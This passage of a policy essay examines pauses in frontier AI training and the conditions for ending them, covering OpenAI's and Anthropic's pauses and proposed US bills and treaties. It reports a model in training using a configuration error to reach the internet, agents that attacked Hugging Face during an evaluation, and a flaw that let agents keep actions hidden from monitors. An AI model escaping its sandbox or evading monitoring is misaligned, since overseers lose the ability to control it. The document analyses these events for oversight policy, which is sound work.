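Much of OpenAI's work continued throughout the pause. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Yet a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was some weeks late partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face". The spokesperson may have been speaking loosely, but people outside the company had no document listing what had stopped.

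OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. A company under competitive pressure could save money by monitoring less once its pause is over, so the conditions for resuming work should still apply after it resumes.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, about three weeks after restarting the large run, OpenAI began another pause because a research model in training had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models with tools until it had fixed the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. OpenAI decided never to resume training the model involved.

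The incident showed that a safeguard can be in place without working. A staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have. It took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving serious alerts covered this one, staff exceeded it by more than an hour and a half. An inspector might have found the fault earlier by planting a test violation before the August restart.

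OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. Sydney Von Arx, who had criticised the narrow access OpenAI gave its assessors, had wondered whether the company would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this" and resume as soon as possible. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's reasons for resuming. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Some of these let agents reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring runs and shutting them down.

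So OpenAI did more than repair the original error, which partly answers Von Arx. But it reported only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that take some effort to exploit could remain, and more capable models will be better at finding them.

A search for flaws can give a rough estimate of how many it has missed if two teams work separately. Suppose each team finds 20 flaws and 10 of these are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws there are. The total is then

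20 × 20 / 10 = 40.

Suppose two teams search separately for flaws, and each finds 20, of which 10 are the same. The estimated total is 40 (20 × 20 ÷ 10). The teams have found 30 different flaws, so about 10 remain. If only 4 of the flaws were the same, the estimated total would be 100, with 64 still to find. The estimate is too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones. Even so, a company could publish the estimate before ending its pause, and it would be more informative than a statement that the company had fixed every flaw it found.

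OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had resumed 22 days earlier, so anyone who thought the evidence too weak could object only after the restart.

Outside evaluators had assessed part of the system, but too early to judge either restart. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July. Among other weaknesses, they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

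The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose those redactions on their own. Apollo later obtained better terms.

### The pause commitment Anthropic dropped

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of its models, Anthropic had said it would stop training if AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. In February 2026 the company replaced this trigger with more flexible responses. One executive argued that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators becoming involved.

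Under Anthropic's old commitment, as under any demand for proof of safety, a company that took the terms literally might never have resumed, while less careful rivals carried on. Anthropic could have kept the trigger for pausing and replaced the requirement of certainty with a stated level of acceptable risk, but that would not have solved the problem of pausing alone.

A board member defended the change by writing that the company no longer wanted to tie itself "to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. A company that expects commercial pressure to affect its judgement has a similar reason to commit itself in advance, because if it keeps its responses flexible, it will decide under that pressure.

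Anthropic still says it would stop under some circumstances. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote on 30 November that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks he would notice that he was wrong and then stop. OpenAI has similarly promised to slow or stop work when it finds the risk unacceptable. Both promises depend on what the companies' leaders believe, and outsiders cannot tell when either promise applies.

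The blog Tech Trenches criticized a pledge Anthropic made in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. It argued that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge, since at least one rival would always refuse.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

In August, after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But at the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that for several weeks it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

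Amodei announced the larger delay in the essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei emphasised that no safety incident had caused the delay.

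During its pause, Anthropic is doing work that might justify ending it. The company has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has started to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and reports fixing more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledged that they will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

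Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January with its progress on safety and security. "Satisfied" is about as vague as the "compelling new evidence" that English ministers wanted on fracking. The figure of 18,000 vulnerabilities does not help much in judging progress, because the total is unknown and one serious flaw may matter more than thousands of trivial ones.

Outsiders have one modest reason to believe the delay is real. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, writing that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining by "more than a month". A company risks legal liability if it makes a false statement in a prospectus, so the disclosure is likely true. But investors have no power to check whether the security is good enough when the delay ends.

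The delay also did not stop Anthropic from selling new models. It released two on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Separately, it has held back the general release of some newer models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

### A fourteen-day wait between models

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human involvement. He has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

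The wait gives researchers time to study the new model, but it ends on a set date, so only a new decision by Anthropic could extend it if they found something alarming. Two weeks is also too short for much outside assessment, since METR took 85 days from starting its work at Anthropic to publishing the results.

The 14-day wait has little effect at present, but it could matter much more if AI development speeds up, as Amodei fears. If it takes 120 days of work to get from one model to its successor, and the work cannot start until the wait is over, the wait adds about 12% to the time between models. If AI shortens the work to 14 days, the wait doubles that time, and if the work takes 2 days, the wait makes it eight times as long. However fast the research becomes, the wait limits development to 26 generations of models a year.

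This assumes that only the new model can do the work. Anthropic can use its previous model during the two weeks, and people can carry on with their research, so the real slowdown will be smaller. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier. Its exemption for safety and security work is reasonable because those teams need to study the new model, but some safety research also makes models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and which as capabilities research.

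### What outsiders could check

In all five cases below, the company that wanted to resume also judged whether it could.

| Pause | Condition for resuming | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week halt | Better isolation and monitoring, with no stated threshold | Nothing while it lasted |
| OpenAI's largest run | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards | Some test results, published after the restart |
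| OpenAI's September pause | The flaw is fixed | One flaw in a widely used compression tool, whose maintainers published a record of it |
| Anthropic's delayed pretraining | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | That it told investors about the delay |
| Anthropic's wait between models | 14 days have passed | Nothing without access to the company's records |

The companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and a training schedule is useful to competitors. But a company could still tell an outside evaluator the condition for ending a pause before it begins and, before it ends, let the evaluator publish only whether the condition has been met. Embedded evaluators could do this well if the companies gave them the full access they promised.

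OpenAI's two accounts of its largest run show why a company should put its condition for ending a pause on record early. If the wording isn't fixed, the condition can shift from evidence about models to requirements for their environment, and the company can still honestly believe it has met the condition. It is hard to say whether OpenAI restarted the run too soon. The September incident shows that at least one safeguard was inadequate, but the public does not know whether the model involved came from that run.

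### The cost of pausing alone

When OpenAI announced its summer pause, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but OpenAI would act on its own in the meantime. The forum post *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* reproduces his statement. In November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They complained that they had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to Infobae.

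Amodei described a similar loss in October, when he wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months by doing so. A company with a three-month lead can delay a release by six weeks and still be ahead, but a second such delay uses up the lead. In practice, the company may then end its pause when a competitor catches up, whatever safety conditions it has announced.

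These pauses nonetheless weaken the argument Anthropic made in February, when it dropped its commitment to pause because one company could not sensibly do so alone. Nine months later, it delayed its own training run alone. Companies can evidently tolerate pauses of a few weeks, but nobody has tested whether one would accept a delay of a year, which the old commitment might have required.

The earlier formula suggests that a company may resume too soon even if it reads the evidence honestly. With the 99-to-1 ratio of harms, the pause should stay until the probability of danger falls below 1%. But a company might bear all the harm from the pause and only a tenth of the harm from lifting it wrongly, through lawsuits and lost customers. If it considered only its own share, it would resume once the probability fell to about 9%. Its managers may well care about the rest of the harm, but investors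 and competitors will push them towards the higher threshold.

The company would lose less by waiting if its rivals paused at the same time. If this cut its loss to a third, the probability above which it would keep waiting would fall from about 9% to about 3%. At a probability of 5%, the company would therefore resume training if it were pausing alone, but keep waiting if it knew that its rivals were waiting too.

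## Exit conditions in proposed AI laws and treaties

A law or treaty could make rival developers pause at the same time and set the condition for resuming before anyone knows which company would benefit. People have proposed such restrictions since 2023, but they have often thought more about how to start them than how to end them.

### The first proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that made AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter left open whether the pause should continue if the rules were unfinished after six months. Critics objected that careful laboratories would stop while others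 caught up. The letter addressed this risk by calling for a verifiable pause that included all key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

Later that year Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which pauses have no fixed length. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They resume once they have analysed the capability and met certain safety thresholds. Because a developer that finds a danger has to pause its own work, it has an incentive to write easy tests. Competition authorities might also object to rivals agreeing to stop work. Alaga and Schuett's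 alternatives include having one auditor test every developer's models and making the scheme a legal requirement.

### From a statement to a treaty

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence requires both scientific consensus and public support before its prohibition is lifted, so neither scientists nor the public could lift it alone. But it doesn't specify who would decide when either condition had been met. That is forgivable in a statement meant to gather signatures, since people who disagree about the details can still sign it. If a legislature copied the wording into a statute, officials or courts would have to settle those details later.

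The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much more specific about both its compute limits and its suggested requirements for lifting the halt. Governments might never meet those requirements, but either the United States or China could probably end the halt by leaving, because the two countries would lead the coalition that runs it. The United States left a treaty on nuclear missiles in 2019, six months after giving notice. An AI treaty with the same notice period would in practice last only as long as both governments preferred it to a race. This makes an endless halt less likely, but the halt could also end without anyone meeting the safety requirements.

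### A pause that ends when a department opens

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development in the United States and permanently ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that a new secretary for AI would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not already been released. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules.

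This threshold is a hundredth of the one in the imaginary statute. The data centre with 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach it in about 28 hours. Of the three training runs suggested earlier for studying how dangers grow with scale, only the smallest (10^24 operations) would remain legal. Taken literally, the ban on modifying and fine-tuning would also stop a developer from training a dangerous flaw out of a model the public already uses.

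In their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors complain that AI companies write their own rules and that nobody can fully predict or control the technology. Opening a department and issuing rules would fix the first problem but not the second, because officials could fill every post and require safety tests even if no test could reliably detect a dangerous model.

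In the bill's defence, developers would still be regulated after the pause ended. They would have to submit plans to the department before developing a system and obtain its approval before releasing the system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause would therefore lead to a licensing system, and the department could assess each model's safety later, when it had the model to examine. The same reasoning made the agency's readiness a sensible criterion for lifting the imaginary moratorium on new licences.

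The reasoning is weaker for dangers that arise before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and another of its models reached the internet during training. Approval before public deployment would have come too late in both cases. Much would depend on whether the department could reject a development plan and had enough evidence to know when it should.

The exit condition is also easy to manipulate. An administration that disliked the pause could hire quickly and issue weak rules, and opponents of AI could prolong the pause by blocking appointments or funding. Similar delays affected the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010. Republican senators who wanted to change the bureau's structure blocked a vote on its leadership, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. "Fully staffed" is a particularly awkward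 test because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. It would be easier to check whether a short list of essential posts had been filled.

The new department would monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities, with advice from scientists. But the pause could end without any findings from that work, and late rules from the department could prolong it even if the findings were favorable.

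*Bern notice*, an opinion piece in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, also objects that a cabinet department with power over which systems may proceed could become politicised. The bill's scientific advisers only partly answer this objection, because their advice would not be binding. Published criteria and a right to sue over a refusal would do more to restrain a secretary who wanted to punish a particular company.

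An earlier Sanders bill has an even less certain ending. The text published by the U.S. Senate (2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) includes demands that data centres use union labour, receive no federal subsidies and not raise electricity bills. A legislator might reasonably want all of these, but the moratorium would continue until Congress had settled its disagreements over wages and energy, even if researchers established that AI models were safe.

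### A permanent ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's other restriction has no exit condition. It would prohibit AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy humanity or take away its power. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that only another act of Congress could undo this prohibition.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, opposes the Sanders-Casar bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment.

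Supporters can reply that Congress can repeal any statute. If scientists solved the safety problem, legislators could change the law, and their vote would give some assurance of public consent. Congress does have that power, but this does not establish what evidence should lead to repeal. Repeal would also need majorities in both chambers and, normally, the president's signature, so a minority could keep the ban in place long after the reasons for it had gone. The 2025 statement, by contrast, describes what would have to change.

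A permanent ban makes more sense for someone who thinks the danger is already established, as Sanders appears to, since he calls AI an existential threat. The ban is then an ordinary safety rule and does not need to be provisional. For those who think nobody can yet estimate the danger, the ban is a precautionary restriction without any of the duties that usually accompany one.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets no conditions for lifting its ban, so its definition of superintelligence matters more than usual. The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might have covered some models already in use. By 23 September, the definition required a system to exceed human performance across most domains.

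The final bill still bans more than superintelligence. It also covers systems with "precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to deceive people, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Almost any chatbot can be made to write something deceptive, so whether the ban covers existing products could depend on how the department interprets "precursor characteristics". The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the ban might be lifted for an individual model if the department accepted that the capability was gone. Researchers would first need a reliable way to tell whether a capability had been removed or only hidden.

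Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that companies in no other industry make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it does not address foreign competition. The bill does more to address the objection, because it directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. If AI Futures Project is right that China would need about a year to catch up, the United States would have roughly that long to negotiate before the pause erased its lead.

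### Testing without a pause

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, takes almost the opposite approach. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Developers would have to take part, and those that didn't would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *S. 2938*. The programme would run for seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

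The Sanders–Casar bill would halt AI development, but the end of the halt would not depend on evidence. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would produce evidence while development continued. Its programme would also cover the right things, since Congress Docket lists loss of control and scheming among the incidents the bill defines.

With testing alone, a dangerous result might arrive after the developer has trained the model, and perhaps after somebody has stolen it. Supporters can reply that testing lets Congress learn which restriction it needs before imposing one. This reply is persuasive if the first serious failures are small enough to learn from.

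The seven-year limit has its own problem. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the energy secretary could change that definition only by a rule that Congress approved. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, then after seven years developers could match today's 10^26-operation model with

10^26 / 3^7 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22

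operations. The 100,000-chip data centre would need less than eight minutes. Nobody should rely on a trend continuing for that long, but even three more years of it would let many models of that capability escape the tests. The programme could thus lose much of its value well before it expired.

A power to suspend particular models, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is narrower than a general pause. An official who suspends one model has usually found something wrong with it, so the obvious exit condition is that the developer fixes the fault and shows that the fix works. Other developers can carry on, so a mistaken suspension does fairly little harm. But a suspension can come too late, and it does nothing about dangers that nobody has found. Audits during development could give earlier warning.

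The FRONTIER Act may soon require such audits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, was rewriting it to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Trahan's office has also posted a discussion draft of a separate bill that defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Such a definition could serve as the criterion for lifting a suspension if it set a measurable level.

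### Where the bills stood after the elections

None of these bills had become law by December 2026. Both versions of the Sanders–Casar bill were in committee after the November elections. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day its sponsors introduced it, and had not reached a floor debate by June. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce these bills.

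Democrats won both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, wants the party to make a pause, regulation and the ban on superintelligence its first priority. Before the election, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The new majorities improve its chances less than one might expect, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need at least four Republican senators even if every Democrat agreed.

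President Trump could then veto the bill. His administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before new models are released, and the Sanders–Casar bill would require approval before release. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have. A compulsory pause before 2029 therefore seems unlikely unless Trump changes his mind or a serious incident persuades many Republicans to support one.

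Any exit that depends on a new statute is harder to use than it looks. If Congress passed a pause with no expiry date, repealing it would face the same 60-vote hurdle in the Senate, and a future president who supported the pause could veto the repeal.

### Waiting periods written into law

Amodei proposes a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successors. This avoids these votes because each wait ends automatically. AI Futures Project would make the wait nine months. The table compares both proposals with the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out. The middle column again assumes that moving from one model to the next takes 120 days of work, which cannot begin until the wait ends. The last column shows the limit that the wait alone would set if AI made that work almost instantaneous.

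| Wait | Time added to 120 days of work | Most generations of models if the work took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 26 a year |
| 60 days | 50% | 6 a year |
| 90 days | 75% | 4 a year |
| 9 months | About 230% | 4 in three years |

An assessment as long as METR's 85-day one at Anthropic would not fit into 60 days, and a 90-day period would leave only five days to read it and act. Nine months would allow a full assessment and several months of public use, during which people might discover failures that testers had missed.

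However, the longer waits, like Anthropic's, would end on schedule whatever the assessment found, so the law would need a separate power to extend them. Defenders of fixed waits can fairly reply that a date doesn't depend on the judgement of a regulator who may be slow, mistaken or under pressure, and that AI Futures' rule could work alongside other limits, such as its ceiling on monthly risk.

The length of the wait also matters for competition. If capability doubles every four months, a developer restricted to models three months old works with AI about 1.7 times less capable than the newest. With models nine months old, the factor is 4.8. The rule would handicap all domestic rivals equally, so none would fall behind another, but it would not affect foreign rivals. A single country could therefore defend a 90-day wait much more easily than a nine-month one, which may need an agreement with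 China. In practice the handicap should be smaller than these figures, because the rule would itself slow the doubling.

A company could also try to get around the rule by training one model continuously and using each new version in its research, so that the model never counts as finished. The law would have to count time from an event that inspectors could find in the company's records, such as the first time staff used a version for research.

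### Limits on chips and on capability

The three Berkeley professors who proposed shared scientific preserves suggest pausing frontier training for about ten years by changing which chips factories make. New chips would be suitable only for running finished models (inference). Customers could keep using AI, and governments would monitor chip factories, which are fewer than AI laboratories.

Existing chips are the main difficulty. If owners retired a fifth of their training chips each year, about half would remain after three years and about a tenth after ten. The restriction would be weakest at the beginning, and owners would probably look after their old chips once they could not replace them. Reinforcement learning also uses much of its computing power to run the model, which inference chips do well. The professors' plan would therefore need inspections of existing data centres for several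 years. However, a restriction on hardware is hard to evade secretly once the old chips have gone.

The restriction would also be slow to lift. If researchers solved the main safety problems in the fourth year, manufacturers would still have to restart production of training chips, which could take a year or more. This delay would be needless if the research was right, but it would give others time to find any mistake. The preserves would make the delay less harmful because scientists there could keep using training chips.

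In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a more flexible limit on capability for the whole industry, which would rise as confidence in safeguards grows. This would work much like a provisional measure, since the restriction eases as the evidence improves. But confidence is subjective, and the companies may become confident sooner than everyone else. A regulator could use a test instead, for instance by raising the limit one step whenever monitors catch every one of 300 planted violations.

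Even a test this simple would sometimes reject a good safeguard. If monitors miss one violation in 1,000, they have a 74% chance of catching 300 in a row, so about a quarter of the time the limit would stay where it was. The regulator could allow a second attempt, but, as with repeated safety tests, it would have to count every failure. It would also need to lower the limit when a safeguard stopped working, because otherwise one good result would raise the limit permanently.

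### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What starts it | When it ends or eases | Who decides | Research or review | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter, 2023 | Laboratories agree, or governments intervene | After at least six months | Laboratories and governments | Writing shared safety rules | Unclear |
| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | A model fails a test | Safety thresholds are met | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | Analysis of the capability | Pause continues |
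| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | A prohibition is adopted | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | None | Ban continues |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Countries join | Alignment solved, misuse controlled | Member governments | Smaller training runs continue | Halt continues |
| Sanders–Casar pause | The bill becomes law | Department is staffed and has rules | The new department | Monitoring; threshold adjusted yearly | Pause continues |
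| Sanders–Casar ban | The bill becomes law | Only if repealed | Congress | Monitoring | Ban continues |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing | The bill becomes law | After seven years | Congress | The tests themselves | Testing lapses |
| Inference-only chips | Governments restrict chip production | After about ten years | Governments | Work at shared preserves | Training chips stay scarce |
| Amodei's wait | A frontier model finishes training | After 60 to 90 days | Nobody; the date is fixed | Time to study the model | Wait ends |
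| AI Futures' wait | A model finishes training | After nine months | Nobody; the date is fixed | Public use reveals failures | Wait ends |
| Altman and Brockman's limit | A model reaches the limit | Confidence in safeguards grows | Whoever judges the safeguards | Evidence about safeguards | Limit stays |

The two American bills seem to have their defaults reversed. The Sanders–Casar pause would be very expensive but has no expiry date, while Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme would be cheap by comparison but lapses after seven years. By the earlier formula for legislative deadlock, with a 10% probability of danger, a pause could continue without a vote for 11 years before lapsing became the better default. If testing prevented half as much harm at a tenth of the cost, it could continue for 55 years. The inputs are guesses, but they would have to be very different to justify letting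 the tests expire before the pause.

The explanation may be political. An expiry date helps a bill attract sceptics, and Hawley and Blumenthal were trying to win votes from both parties. Sanders and Casar were also publicising their position before an election, and they had little reason to weaken a bill that was unlikely to pass.

The proposals also differ in whom they require people to trust. Fixed waits require very little trust, because a regulator cannot shorten or prolong them. The Sanders–Casar pause relies on a department that does not exist yet, and Altman and Brockman's limit relies on whoever measures the safeguards. People who fear regulators more than AI will prefer fixed dates, while those who think a single training run could be catastrophic will want someone to have the power to say no, even if that person might use it for too long.
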